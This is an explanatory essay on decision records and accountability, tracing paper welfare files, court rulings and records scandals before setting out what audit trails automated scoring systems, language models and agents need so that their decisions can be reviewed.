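# Records and Accountability When Algorithms Make Consequential Decisions

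## What a decision file was and what it made possible

A decision file is the set of papers that an institution keeps on one decision about a person: the application, evidence, interview notes, drafts, letters, reasons and signatures. Welfare offices, employers and banks kept such files for most of the twentieth century. Officials wrote the papers largely for their own use, but a person who wanted to fight a decision could often obtain some of them, and could sometimes question the people who had written them. Software now makes many decisions of this kind, or shapes them so strongly that the human in charge rarely departs from its output. The term "automated decision" covers both cases. These decisions usually still leave some record, but it is harder to say whether that record is useful to the person affected or to a court.

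### A welfare case in New York, about 1975

A caseworker in New York City might begin to doubt that a mother still qualified for the aid she lived on from Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash program for poor families that the federal government and the states paid for jointly. For example, a pay stub might not match the income on her form. The U.S. Supreme Court described the city's procedure for such cases in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which made a hearing compulsory before aid was cut off. The caseworker first had to discuss the doubt with the mother. A caseworker who still thought her ineligible recommended to a unit supervisor that the aid end. If the supervisor agreed, the supervisor wrote to the mother and gave the reasons. At least two officials had therefore taken a position on the case before the letter went out, and one would expect the folder to hold the pay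 stub, the caseworker's notes, the recommendation and some mark of the supervisor's agreement.

By 1975 federal rules governed what came next, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Feld v. Berger* (1976) sets them out. The agency had to mail its notice at least ten days before the change took effect. The notice had to state the reasons for the change, cite the specific regulations supporting them and explain the right to a hearing. If the mother asked for a hearing in time, her payments continued at the old level until the decision. Before the hearing she could examine her case file and any other document the agency planned to use. An independent state officer presided at the hearing, where the mother could speak, offer evidence and cross-examine the witnesses against her. If she lost, she could challenge the decision in court.

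A footnote to *Feld* describes a real dispute of this sort. The welfare department told a mother of four that it would reduce her twice-monthly checks to recover an overpayment, which it alleged she had obtained by fraud. She denied the charge and demanded her file, which she said contained evidence to disprove it. After some delay, the department let her lawyer read the file, and she got her aid back after the hearing. The footnote omits what the lawyer found, so it is unclear whether the file won her the case. But she knew that the file existed, roughly what was in it, and whom to ask for it.

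### Weber's office

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, gave the best-known account of offices that work like this. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes it as an ideal type, or model, of a hierarchical, rule-bound and impersonal body of trained officials. *Max Weber and the Analysis of Modern Bureaucratic Organization*, which Lutzker (1982) wrote for fellow archivists, explains that Weber wanted a precise list of features to compare with real offices, so "ideal" is not meant as praise. He based the list largely on the German civil service.

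Files are one of the main features on that list. In *Bureaucracy* (1921), Weber wrote that the management of a modern office is based on written documents, which the office preserves in their original or draft form, and that it therefore needs a staff of scribes. The other features help explain why. Rules fix what each office may decide, so somebody has to be able to check afterwards which rule an official applied. Higher offices supervise lower ones and hear appeals from them, so they need a written record of decisions they did not witness. Official business is kept separate from the official's private life and letters, so the papers belong to the office and remain there when the official leaves, and a new caseworker can continue from the same file.

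Lutzker adds that superiors could use the files to monitor an official's performance, and that old decisions served as precedents for new ones. He warns that the records do not always reflect how an office ran.

In Weber's account, only other officials read the file. A citizen can appeal to a higher office, but nothing on his list lets the citizen read it.

### How outsiders got in

In the United States the right to look inside came from legislation, and for federal agencies three statutes did most of the work.

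The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people whom a federal agency has harmed challenge the agency in court. It also requires an agency that denies a written request to briefly state its grounds. The act directs the court to review "the whole record", also called the administrative record, which is all the material the agency considered. A thin file therefore put the agency at risk as well as the citizen, because the agency had to defend its decision from what was in the file.

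The Federal Records Act of 1950 requires the head of each agency to make and keep "adequate and proper documentation" of the agency's decisions and procedures, partly to protect the rights of the people those decisions affect. Officials may destroy records only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved.

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 opened the records to people with no case of their own. Anyone may ask a federal agency for a record without saying why. The agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies, and must justify any refusal if the requester sues. One exemption protects much of the agency's internal discussion, including drafts.

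None of the three applied to a county welfare office or a bank. The mother's right to her file came from a regulation that was a condition of federal welfare funding. Private firms gave up their papers mostly in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to produce documents and witnesses.

Agencies resisted the welfare regulation even where its wording was plain. Illinois kept full case files but showed claimants only the items it planned to use against them. In *Areizaga v. Quern* (1977), Judge Bernard Decker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered the state to open the whole file. He refused the state's requests to exempt internal communications, medical and psychological reports, and documents that held opinions rather than facts. If the department could withhold anything it labeled opinion, it could control what evidence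 claimants had to use against it. Claimants seldom had legal training, and the department's file was the most practical place for them to find evidence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit adopted Decker's reasoning in *Areizaga v. Quern* (1978).

The main argument against opening entire files was workload. Dissenting in *Dunbar v. Toia*, a New York case that reached the same result as Decker's ruling, Jasen argued that the notice already told recipients what the hearing would be about, so they needed only the evidence the agency would offer. He thought full access to the files would hamper the handling of some 100,000 hearing requests a year. The burden was no doubt real, but the argument works only if the papers the agency leaves out cannot help the recipient, and the mother of four said that the papers left out in her case could help her.

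The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977) reported substantial evidence that some states went on denying AFDC clients their files before a hearing, even after courts had upheld the right to see them. The federal departments in charge seemed to lack the resources to stop the states.

### From seeing a file to holding someone to account

Reading a file is different from holding somebody to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

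In the New York case, the actor is the welfare department and the forum is the hearing officer, whose decision a court can review. The department explains itself in the letter and again at the hearing. The officer and the mother ask questions, the officer decides, and if the department loses, it has to keep paying. A forum can also be an auditor, a legislature or a journalist.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since having to explain oneself and argue the point might be enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the looser word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, for example, often has no formal power to punish but can still get a wrong put right.

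By this definition, openness alone does not make an agency accountable. An agency could publish every file it has without any particular body having to read them or any official having to reply. The forum also reviews a decision only after it has been made, so it has to rely on whatever evidence remains.

### Five things in one folder

What was left in the mother's case did several separate jobs, which are easy to run together because they all came out of the same folder:

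- a trace made at the time, meaning the notes, reports and drafts that officials wrote while they were deciding and before they knew of any dispute
- stated reasons, the grounds that the office gave to the person
- access, so that somebody outside the office could read the trace
- people whom the forum could question, such as the caseworker or a doctor
- a named person who answered for the decision

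The last two items are separate because a clerk who knows everything about a case may have no responsibility for it. That responsibility may belong to a commissioner who has thousands of cases and knows nothing about any of them.

Each of the five can exist without the others, and the welfare cases of the 1970s happen to supply most of the combinations. Illinois before Decker's order had the trace and kept outsiders away from it. In *Feld* the main plaintiffs were four nursing-home residents, aged 62 to 82, whom New York City wanted to move to homes with less care. The city let them see one document, which stated the reasons for the transfer, and refused them the rest of the file. They had reasons without access. One of them, Feld, also got her hearing, and with it the chance to question people; her lawyer let it go by default, because she felt she could not prepare without the papers. (Judge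 Edward Weinfeld, who had three levels of government in front of him disagreeing about rules that they had written themselves, called the situation "a mess".)

In a disability case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the file was fuller but the recipient had nobody to question. Eldridge had drawn benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a bad back. In March 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire. He answered that he was no better and listed his doctors. The agency collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended in May. It gave as reasons that his diabetes was under control, his back moved well enough, and no emotional problem kept him from all work. He wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had the evidence to prove him disabled.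 In July he learned that the payments would stop.

The trace here was good. The agency's manual required written medical evidence with its source identified. Eldridge was given reasons, and although claimants could not read the medical reports in their own files, any representative they chose could, even a friend. He did not get a hearing before his benefits stopped. The Court held that he was not entitled to one, because such cases depend mostly on doctors' written reports and less on whether a witness is telling the truth. He could have asked for a hearing afterwards, but claimants who did so did not get a decision until more than a year after their benefits stopped.

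An official can also give reasons for a decision without leaving any record of how it was made. For example, the official might decide on a hunch, write nothing down and compose a respectable letter the next day. Lawyers call the reasons in such a letter a post hoc rationale, a justification that may not be what produced the decision. A reader who has only the letter can hardly tell whether it was.

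Finally, people can be named as responsible for a decision even when there is no record of it. In *Page v. Preisser*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa in 1979, a welfare recipient sued the state commissioner and two supervisors in the Pottawattamie County office by name, both as officials and as individuals. She could have done so even if their files had been empty. Conversely, a committee like the one whose periodic review led to the transfers in *Feld* can keep good minutes without any one member having to answer for the result.

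### What software replaces

Four kinds of system now do parts of this work. They differ in how they reach a result and in which step of the mother's case they take over.

A rule-based program applies conditions that programmers have written in advance, such as ending aid when monthly income exceeds a certain figure. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that Colorado's rule-based benefits system made decisions with more than 900 rules that the state had never put out for public comment. Some of the rules were wrong, and the system ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid coverage based on income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. In the mother's case, such a program would replace both the caseworker's comparison of the facts with the regulations and the supervisor's check of the result. A programmer who misreads a regulation causes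 errors in every case that meets the condition, not just in the cases one caseworker handles. But the program's rules are written down, so an outsider who obtains them can read exactly what it will do, which was never possible with a caseworker's habits.

Software can also leave no one to question about a decision. Calo and Citron recount that in 2016 Arkansas stopped relying on a nurse's home visit to judge how much care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked.

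A statistical score is a numerical estimate, calculated by a program from past cases, of how likely some event is for a person with given characteristics. Courts in Wisconsin and Washington, D.C. have used such scores to judge the risk that criminal defendants pose. In a welfare office, a score would most naturally replace the caseworker's first doubt. The program would rank all recipients by their estimated chance of an overpayment, and staff would investigate those at the top of the list. The mother in the opening example could have explained the pay stub that made the caseworker doubt her, but it is much less clear how she could respond to a score of 0.8.

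A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes text in response to a prompt, which is the instructions and material a user gives it. Suppose the welfare office gives a model the mother's forms, her bank statements and the caseworker's notes, and asks it for a letter explaining why her aid should end. The model's letter then replaces the supervisor's, and it may well be clearer. But the supervisor who signed the old letter had also agreed to the decision, and so was at least in a position to know the reasons for it. The office may have already decided on other grounds before it asks the model for a letter, and the model will still supply reasons.

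An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as databases, email and payment systems, that let it carry out a series of actions toward a goal. An agent in the same office could find the mismatch in the mother's income, request wage data from her employer, write and send the letter, and stop the payment on the eleventh day if no reply came, replacing the whole chain of people. In the paper office, much of the trace existed because one person had to tell another something. The caseworker had to persuade the supervisor, and the supervisor had to inform the mother. An agent that does all the steps itself has no colleague to persuade, and its record depends on what its designers chose to save. They are likely to save at least a log, a machine-made list of events with their times. The entry for the mother might consist of her case number, the hour and the words "payment stopped".

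## How far paper records in fact constrained decisions

The evidence is mixed both on whether paper files made officials more careful and on whether they let outsiders find out how a decision was made. Files exposed some very large wrongs, though usually late, and some people who expected outsiders to read their files put less in them. A log entry that reads "payment stopped" compares badly with the mother's folder in New York, but that comparison assumes that folders did both jobs.

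### The tobacco companies' papers

The American tobacco lawsuits are probably the best example of paper records holding decision-makers to account. Smokers had been suing cigarette makers since 1954, and *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* reports that for more than 40 years the industry boasted of never having lost. In 1994 the state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield sued the companies, and a 1998 settlement required them to release millions of pages of internal documents. These went into depositories in Minnesota and in Guildford, England, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*, and a second settlement, with the attorneys general of 46 states, required the companies to put documents online. The public collection eventually passed 47 million pages. It showed that the industry had hidden how harmful smoking was and had misled governments and customers,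 and later plaintiffs used it as evidence.

None of this stopped the conduct at the time. Smokers were already suing when employees wrote many of these papers, so the companies had reason to think that a court might ask for them. Some of the papers are also missing. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a history of the industry's joint international bodies based on about 1,000 of the documents, describes its account as probably conservative because the companies had a record of destroying documents. The companies still withhold other papers as privileged or confidential. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, these include drafts of presentations that three companies made to an expert committee on less harmful tobacco products. That study also found evidence in the surviving papers of close coordination among the companies' scientists,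 lawyers and executives, but could not prove that the presentations had changed the committee's conclusions.

And the release covered only the companies that had settled. Japan Tobacco was not one of them, and its activities stayed opaque.

### Iran-Contra and the backup tapes

In the mid-1980s, staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that advises the president on foreign policy, secretly sold arms to Iran to win the release of American hostages. They passed the profits to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The two main participants were Oliver North and his boss, the national security adviser John Poindexter. According to *Preserving the U.S. Government's White House Electronic Mail* (Wallace, 1998), they ran much of the scheme over the NSC's internal e-mail. Poindexter had set up a direct channel so that North's messages would bypass the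 secretariat that normally filtered them.

When the scheme became public in November 1986, North deleted 736 messages and Poindexter deleted 5,012, one at a time, but neither man could delete the backup tapes. The office that ran the system had set some aside, and investigators compared three snapshots of the two men's storage, from just before and after the story broke, to see which messages were missing. The Nation's *The First E-mail Scandal, Long Before Hillary Clinton* reports that career staff who were supposed to recycle the tapes gave them to the FBI instead.

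Handwritten notes mattered too, including some kept by Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. The Office of the Independent Counsel's *Part VIII Officers of the Department of Defense* reports that his and other withheld notes showed that he and other senior officials knew much more about the arms sales than they had first testified. Prosecutors indicted Weinberger in 1992, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned him before trial. The National Archives notes that an appeals panel threw out North's three convictions and Poindexter's five, in North's case because testimony he had given to Congress under immunity had tainted the trial. In Bovens's terms, the forum received an explanation and passed judgment, but few of the consequences lasted.

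In January 1989 the National Security Archive, a nonprofit library of declassified documents, learned by chance from a government archivist that the White House was about to erase the remaining Reagan-era tapes. It went to court with less than 48 hours to spare. The government replied that staff had been told to print any e-mail that counted as a record, so anything left on the computers was either an extra copy or not a record.

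In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that agencies could not discard electronic messages without the Archivist's approval just because they had printed them. A printout might show that a message had gone to "List A" without naming anyone on the list, and it would not show when a recipient had opened the message. The court called such printouts "dismembered documents" and compared them to memos with the "to" and "from" cut off. Because the printouts left out so much, the electronic versions were still federal records in their own right. The court also held that the agencies could not simply declare seven years of e-mail not worth keeping, citing an earlier case's observation that agencies have a built-in incentive to get rid of records of their mistakes. The agencies also had to check periodically how their staff were keeping electronic records,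 as the Archivist's regulations required.

The ruling matters for software because a system can save the full text of a decision and still lose the evidence of who was responsible. In a scandal, people mostly want to know who knew what and when, which the printouts recorded least well.

Saving any of this e-mail also took a good deal of luck. The Iran-Contra messages survived because of a backup routine and a few conscientious staff, and the rest because of a chance tip. North and Poindexter wrote freely because they thought nobody else would read their messages. The NSC responded to the scandal by telling its staff to store as little as possible on e-mail and to treat it as a substitute for the telephone.

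### What people do when they expect questions

Few files reach a court, so if records improved decisions in general, they must have done so mostly before any review took place. A caseworker who knows that any case might end in a hearing, but can't predict which will, has a reason to take care over all of them. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea by telling only some participants in an experiment that they will have to justify their judgments.

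Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how accountability affects judgment and found that it could reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learned of it before they had formed an opinion and did not know what their audience believed. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how people reached a judgment than about the result. Philip Tetlock told *Government Executive* (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and described the useful kind as "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

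*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that shows what happens when those conditions are missing. People who knew their audience's views and had not yet taken a position moved toward those views, which took little effort. People who did not know the audience's views thought more flexibly and considered more sides of the question. But people who had already committed themselves put most of their mental effort into justifying what they had said. A file written by someone already committed to a decision may be long and well argued, but it will be of little use for judging whether the decision was right.

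Other studies fit this pattern. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which accountable people gave more realistic probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their own hypothesis. In other experiments they list, accountable people put more money into failing investments, let nearly worthless information sway them, or avoided risk more or less indiscriminately.

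The welfare rules of 1975 came fairly close to the helpful conditions. The hearing officer was independent, and the caseworker would seldom have known in advance what that officer thought. But the unit supervisor read the caseworker's recommendation first, and the caseworker presumably knew the supervisor's views well. The 1989 experiment suggests that if the supervisor liked to see cases closed, the caseworker would lean toward closing them without thinking very hard. Also, by the time of a hearing, the department had already announced that it would cut the mother's aid, so its staff had a position to defend.

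It is also doubtful how far the laboratory results apply to offices. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) points out that most experiments on accountability for procedure deliberately leave people unsure what a good procedure would be. Real offices have manuals and habits that define good procedure, so staff can satisfy a reviewer by following the usual practice even when it is bad. *Do the Right Thing* describes one of the few tests with working professionals, a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Expected scrutiny therefore probably changed how officials worked, but it can't be assumed to have improved their decisions on average.

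### Keeping things out of the file

People with something to hide can keep a matter out of the file more easily than they can decide it well. They can discuss it by phone, which leaves no text, or, if they have to write it down, use a euphemism that may get past a casual reader. British American Tobacco's papers refer to the "transit" trade in China. *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco* explains that "transit" was a code word for smuggled cigarettes. The researchers Lee and Collin compared the company's sales figures with official documents and found large gaps between the imports that companies reported and what they actually sold. The euphemism eventually failed only because the researchers had a second set of records to check it against.

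Destroying records can look like routine file management. In 2001, as investigators increased their scrutiny of the energy company Enron, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large quantities of Enron papers after managers reminded them of the firm's document retention policy. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

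Newer software can delete records automatically. In 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing an antitrust case against Google in San Francisco, found that the company had left employees to decide which chats to keep for the lawsuit, while chats with the history setting off were deleted after 24 hours. In March 2025 senior U.S. officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal, with some messages set to disappear after one week and others after four. As with Iran-Contra, the evidence survived by accident. The national security adviser had mistakenly added a journalist, Jeffrey Goldberg of *The Atlantic*, to the group, which is how the public learned of the discussion.

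A complete and honest file can also fail to show whether the work was done well. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, auditors increasingly checked whether an organization had a system for controlling its work, and less often checked the work itself. Organizations then learned to produce whatever auditors could check. Sometimes staff kept this paperwork apart from their real work, so the audit changed little, and sometimes the paperwork came to dominate the work and made it worse. Power called the results "rituals of verification". His book does not measure how many audits are like this. Tetlock and Mellers report the same worry about intelligence agencies, where critics fear that rules about proper analysis could become "Potemkin-village facades" to deflect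 awkward questions from outside.

### When a court may ask what an official was thinking

American courts mostly forbid questioning senior federal officials about their decisions, even when the file is evasively written and questioning them would be the obvious remedy.

The rule comes from *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute over the maximum rates the Secretary of Agriculture had set for agents selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. When the agents challenged the rates, the trial court let their lawyers question the secretary at length about how much of the record he had studied and how far he had consulted his subordinates. The Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that nobody may question a judge about how he reached a judgment, and that an official in the secretary's position deserves the same respect. Yet in 1936,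 in an earlier round of the same dispute, the Court had ruled that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the secretary had to consider the evidence himself. The 1941 decision left the agents almost no way to find out whether he had.

There are decent arguments for the rule. A cabinet secretary makes thousands of decisions and without it could spend every working day in depositions. Subordinates might also stop giving frank advice if a lawyer could later ask about it.

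The exception comes from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a highway through a park in Memphis (the route was never built), although Congress had forbidden this wherever a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. He had written no findings. The government defended him with affidavits prepared for the lawsuit, which the Supreme Court dismissed as post hoc rationalizations. The Court sent the case back for review on the full administrative record, and said the judge could require the officials who took part to testify if the record did not explain the decision. Where an official has made findings at the time, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior before the officials can be questioned.

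Together the two cases give agencies a good reason to put their findings in writing, because a secretary without them may have to testify. But a secretary who signs adequate findings, perhaps drafted by a staff lawyer, will hardly ever have to say where they came from, so for such officials the file largely replaced questioning. The welfare recipient in New York was better off because she could cross-examine the witnesses against her.

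A dispute over the 2020 census shows that a court can test an official's stated reason without his testimony. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he had added a citizenship question because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. In 2018 the Supreme Court blocked his deposition. But the plaintiffs had obtained e-mails and other officials' testimony, which showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. In 2019 the Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

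### The presumption of regularity

Under the presumption of regularity, courts also assume that officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence that they have not. If an agency certifies that an administrative record is complete, the judge will usually accept that, and a challenger who suspects that something is missing has to show why. Courts could hardly cope without some such assumption, since no judge can check how every file was put together. But it means that a paper record's force in court came partly from trust in the people who kept it.

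Since January 2025 a number of federal judges have withdrawn that trust from the Trump administration in particular cases. Goodman, Watt and colleagues (2026), in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)*, sort the executive branch's departures from regular conduct into categories, and treat them as the basis on which courts no longer grant the presumption. One example comes from Chicago. In November 2025 Judge Sara Ellis compared immigration agents' reports on their use of force with footage from their body cameras, and found that the reports were often inaccurate. At least one agent had given ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked it to write the narrative for a report. (An appeals court had by then suspended her order restricting the agents' tactics, as too broad.)

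Cases in which judges departed from the presumption cannot show how often judges still apply it, and in routine cases about benefits or licenses they presumably do. The presumption was always open to rebuttal, so a judge who drops it in one case has not abolished it. Dropping it does change the evidence the judge needs. Ellis could test the written reports because the cameras had made a second record that the agents had not composed.

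### Honest reasons that may be wrong

Even if a court let a lawyer ask an official for the real reasons, and the official answered in good faith, the answer could still be wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the photograph that the person had *not* chosen, then asked the person to explain the choice.

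People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Even with unlimited time and two faces that looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of switches. Including switches that people mentioned only in the interview afterwards, the total was at most 26% of all trials.

Most of the other participants explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, as if someone who had picked a blonde said she chose her for her dark hair. These reasons cannot have produced the choice. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch scored them all for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between switched and unswitched cases. A few people gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, so some still had their true reason.

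The experiment is limited as evidence about officials, because the choice of a face mattered little and participants had no rules or documents to consult, whereas a caseworker can point to a pay stub and a regulation. It shows that a confident, detailed and sincere explanation can have nothing to do with the choice, and that a listener may be unable to tell, though it does not show that people's reasons are usually false. Asking promptly does not solve the problem, since the participants gave their reasons within moments. A note of which face each person had pointed to would have exposed every switch.

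### What software has to match

If caseworkers could not reliably report the reasons for their decisions, it would be unfair to hold software to a higher standard by requiring it to reveal the true cause of every decision to be considered as good as paper. The mother of four in *Feld* needed to see the evidence behind the fraud charge so that she could compare it with what she knew about her own income. She could check that evidence without knowing what any official had been thinking, but she also needed an independent officer who could act on any mistake she found. A system that stores the income figure it used, the source of that figure and the rule it applied would serve her about as well as the folder did, provided she could get the record in time.

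Evidence on paper was hard to destroy because several people usually held a copy or kept their own notes, and an official would have had to reach all of them. A person whose payments are stopped is worse off than she would have been with paper records if the department or its software supplier holds the only log and can overwrite it. Programs can improve on the old office much more easily in consistency, because staff can run a program twice on the same case with one fact changed, which nobody could do with a caseworker.

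## What must be saved for an automated decision to leave a record

An audit trail is a time-ordered record complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct how a system reached a particular decision and who took part. The computer systems that decided welfare claims in Colorado and Texas in the mid-2000s had no such record. The law professor Danielle Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the designers could have included one and chose not to.

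Colorado launched its system for handling Medicaid, food stamps and cash welfare in September 2004. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, many because programmers had written wrong rules into it. The share of food stamp decisions that were wrong rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. State auditors sampled individual cases and found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases, though many of those errors presumably did not change the benefit. Caseworkers had to enter made-up data to get around the program's mistakes, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

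Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps who lost her apartment, stayed with her sister for two weeks, and now lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could raise her benefit. It would have counted her as homeless even while she was with her sister, because the stay lasted less than 90 days. A caseworker picks her living situation from a list and must also answer whether she is a "beggar", a question with no basis in federal or state policy. The program then classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have entered the stay with the sister wrongly, a programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives, or the answer about begging may have counted against her. Without an audit trail, neither she nor the caseworker can tell which happened, or whether the error affects only her, as a wrong entry would, or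 everyone in her position, as a wrong rule would.

Citron proposed that every automated decision system should record who entered each fact and which rule the program applied at each small step. Most of the cost is in building this feature. She wanted the law to require it because a contractor trying to keep its price down would otherwise leave it out.

### Logs, audit trails, documentation and explanations

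Vendors and agencies use several terms for different kinds of software records, and an agency can have many records of one kind and none of another.

A log of the woman's case might contain the line "14:02, case 40817, homeless status: no". An audit trail would add that a named caseworker entered "staying with relative" at 13:58 and that the program then applied a particular rule, as worded that day. System documentation (manuals, design papers and test results) describes how the program is supposed to treat everyone. Colorado's documentation could have stated the homelessness rule correctly while the program applied a different one. An explanation is an account of why the decision came out as it did. It is usually written afterwards and may be a post hoc rationale.

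The international records-management standard ISO 15489 sets out archivists' own tests for a good record. A record should be authentic, meaning that it comes from the person and time shown on it. It should be reliable, giving a full and accurate account of what happened. It should have integrity, which means that nobody has altered it without authority. It should also be usable, so that people can find, open and interpret it.

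Software records often pass some of these tests and fail others. The log line about case 40817 may be authentic and unaltered, but it has too little detail to be a reliable account of the decision. A saved version number is no longer usable for most purposes once the supplier has deleted that version of the model. A letter written by a language model is an authentic record of what the model wrote, but not necessarily a reliable record of why the office cut somebody's aid.

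### One loan, item by item

Suppose a lender refuses a man a car loan. He has uploaded three months of bank statements. The lender's software buys his credit report from a bureau and sends the statements to a language model, which the lender rents from an AI company. The software prompts the model for his average monthly income and includes a page on irregular earnings from the lender's policy manual. The model returns $3,150. A statistical scoring model then combines that figure with the credit report and puts his chance of default at 8.3%. The lender refuses anyone above 8%, although a rule applied afterward turns some refusals into offers of a smaller loan. A loan officer looks at the result and confirms it. The man believes he earns about $3,900 a month.

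To reconstruct this refusal, an outsider would need all of the following.

| Item | What nobody can establish without it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and its source: the statements as uploaded, the credit report as received | Whether the software had the right man and the right figures. The bureau may have corrected its report since | The lender; the bureau for the origin of its data |
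| Prompt, including standing instructions that the officer never sees | Whether it asked for income before or after tax, or told the model to ignore cash deposits | The lender, or the software vendor that wrote it |
| Retrieved documents | Which edition of the policy page the model received | The lender |
| Version of the language model and of the score | Whether the lender had tested the versions that it used that day | The AI company; the supplier of the score |
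| Settings | How much randomness went into the answer, and whether a length limit cut it short | The software vendor; the AI company for default values |
| Raw outputs: $3,150 and 8.3% | Whether the error arose in reading the statements or in scoring | The lender or its vendor |
| Threshold | Whether 8.3% meant refusal on that date | The lender |
| Later processing | Why he did not get the offer of a smaller loan | The lender or its vendor |
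| Human edits and approval | Whether the officer changed a figure, and how long the officer looked | The lender |

Two of the rows would help the man most. If he can see the $3,150 next to his own statements, he can point out, without knowing how the model works, that it missed the deposits from his second job. The version and settings matter more to a regulator who suspects the same error affected thousands of other applicants.

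An agent needs a longer record because it takes actions as well as giving answers. In the welfare office described earlier, an agent asked an employer for wage data, sent the mother a letter and stopped her payment on the eleventh day. The record of each step has to include which tool the agent used, the exact request it sent and the reply. If the employer sent back the wages of another woman with the same name, only the saved reply would show the mistake.

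The record also has to identify whose authority the agent acted under. If the agent worked through a caseworker's account, the payment system's log will name the caseworker, who may not have been involved. So the office needs to record which account the agent used, who gave it permission to stop payments and within what limits, and whether anyone approved this particular stop. The White House e-mail printouts had a similar gap, since they could omit who sent or received a message.

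### Records that several companies hold

The man with the car loan has dealt only with the lender, but at least three other companies hold some of the information behind the decision. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, point out that organisations mostly lose track of data once it passes to another piece of software or another firm. A lender that receives a credit report, for example, may not know which bank reported a late payment, or on what terms. Singh, Cobbe and Norval propose recording what went into a decision, what happened at each step, and what other systems then did with the result, which they call decision provenance. Recording those later uses would matter to the man if the lender's refusal fed into somebody else's decision about him.

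A lender that wants these records from its suppliers should require them in the contract, since a supplier has little reason to hand them over once a dispute has begun. In Australia, an applicant asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies but could not find out, because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) cites this case and recommends that buyers secure the right to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information.

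Their main argument is about what to record. They start from English administrative law, under which courts mostly ask whether an official followed a proper process and much less often whether the decision was right. An official must, for example, consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can check an automated decision for this without understanding how the model works internally, from a record of the factors the designers chose, the data they trained the model on, what staff entered in the case and the model's output.

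Cobbe and colleagues call a system "reviewable" if its owners keep records at four stages. Commissioning records cover why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it assessed and what it bought from whom. Model-building records cover the data, training and tests. Decision-making records cover inputs, outputs, what staff did and what followed from the decision. Investigation records cover audits and what the organisation disclosed to outsiders. Cobbe and colleagues include all four stages because a fault often begins outside the model, for instance when a manager uses a tool for a purpose nobody tested it for. They also insist that the record of each decision capture what actually happened, since daily practice tends to drift from the manual, as with Colorado's made-up data.

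They advise organisations against recording everything, because a mass of material can hide the important parts as effectively as a refusal to disclose them. Each record should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will ask for it. This advice is sensible, but it lets the organisation that may have to answer for its decisions judge which records are "proportionate". That organisation has the same incentive to get rid of records of its mistakes that the court noticed in the White House e-mail case.

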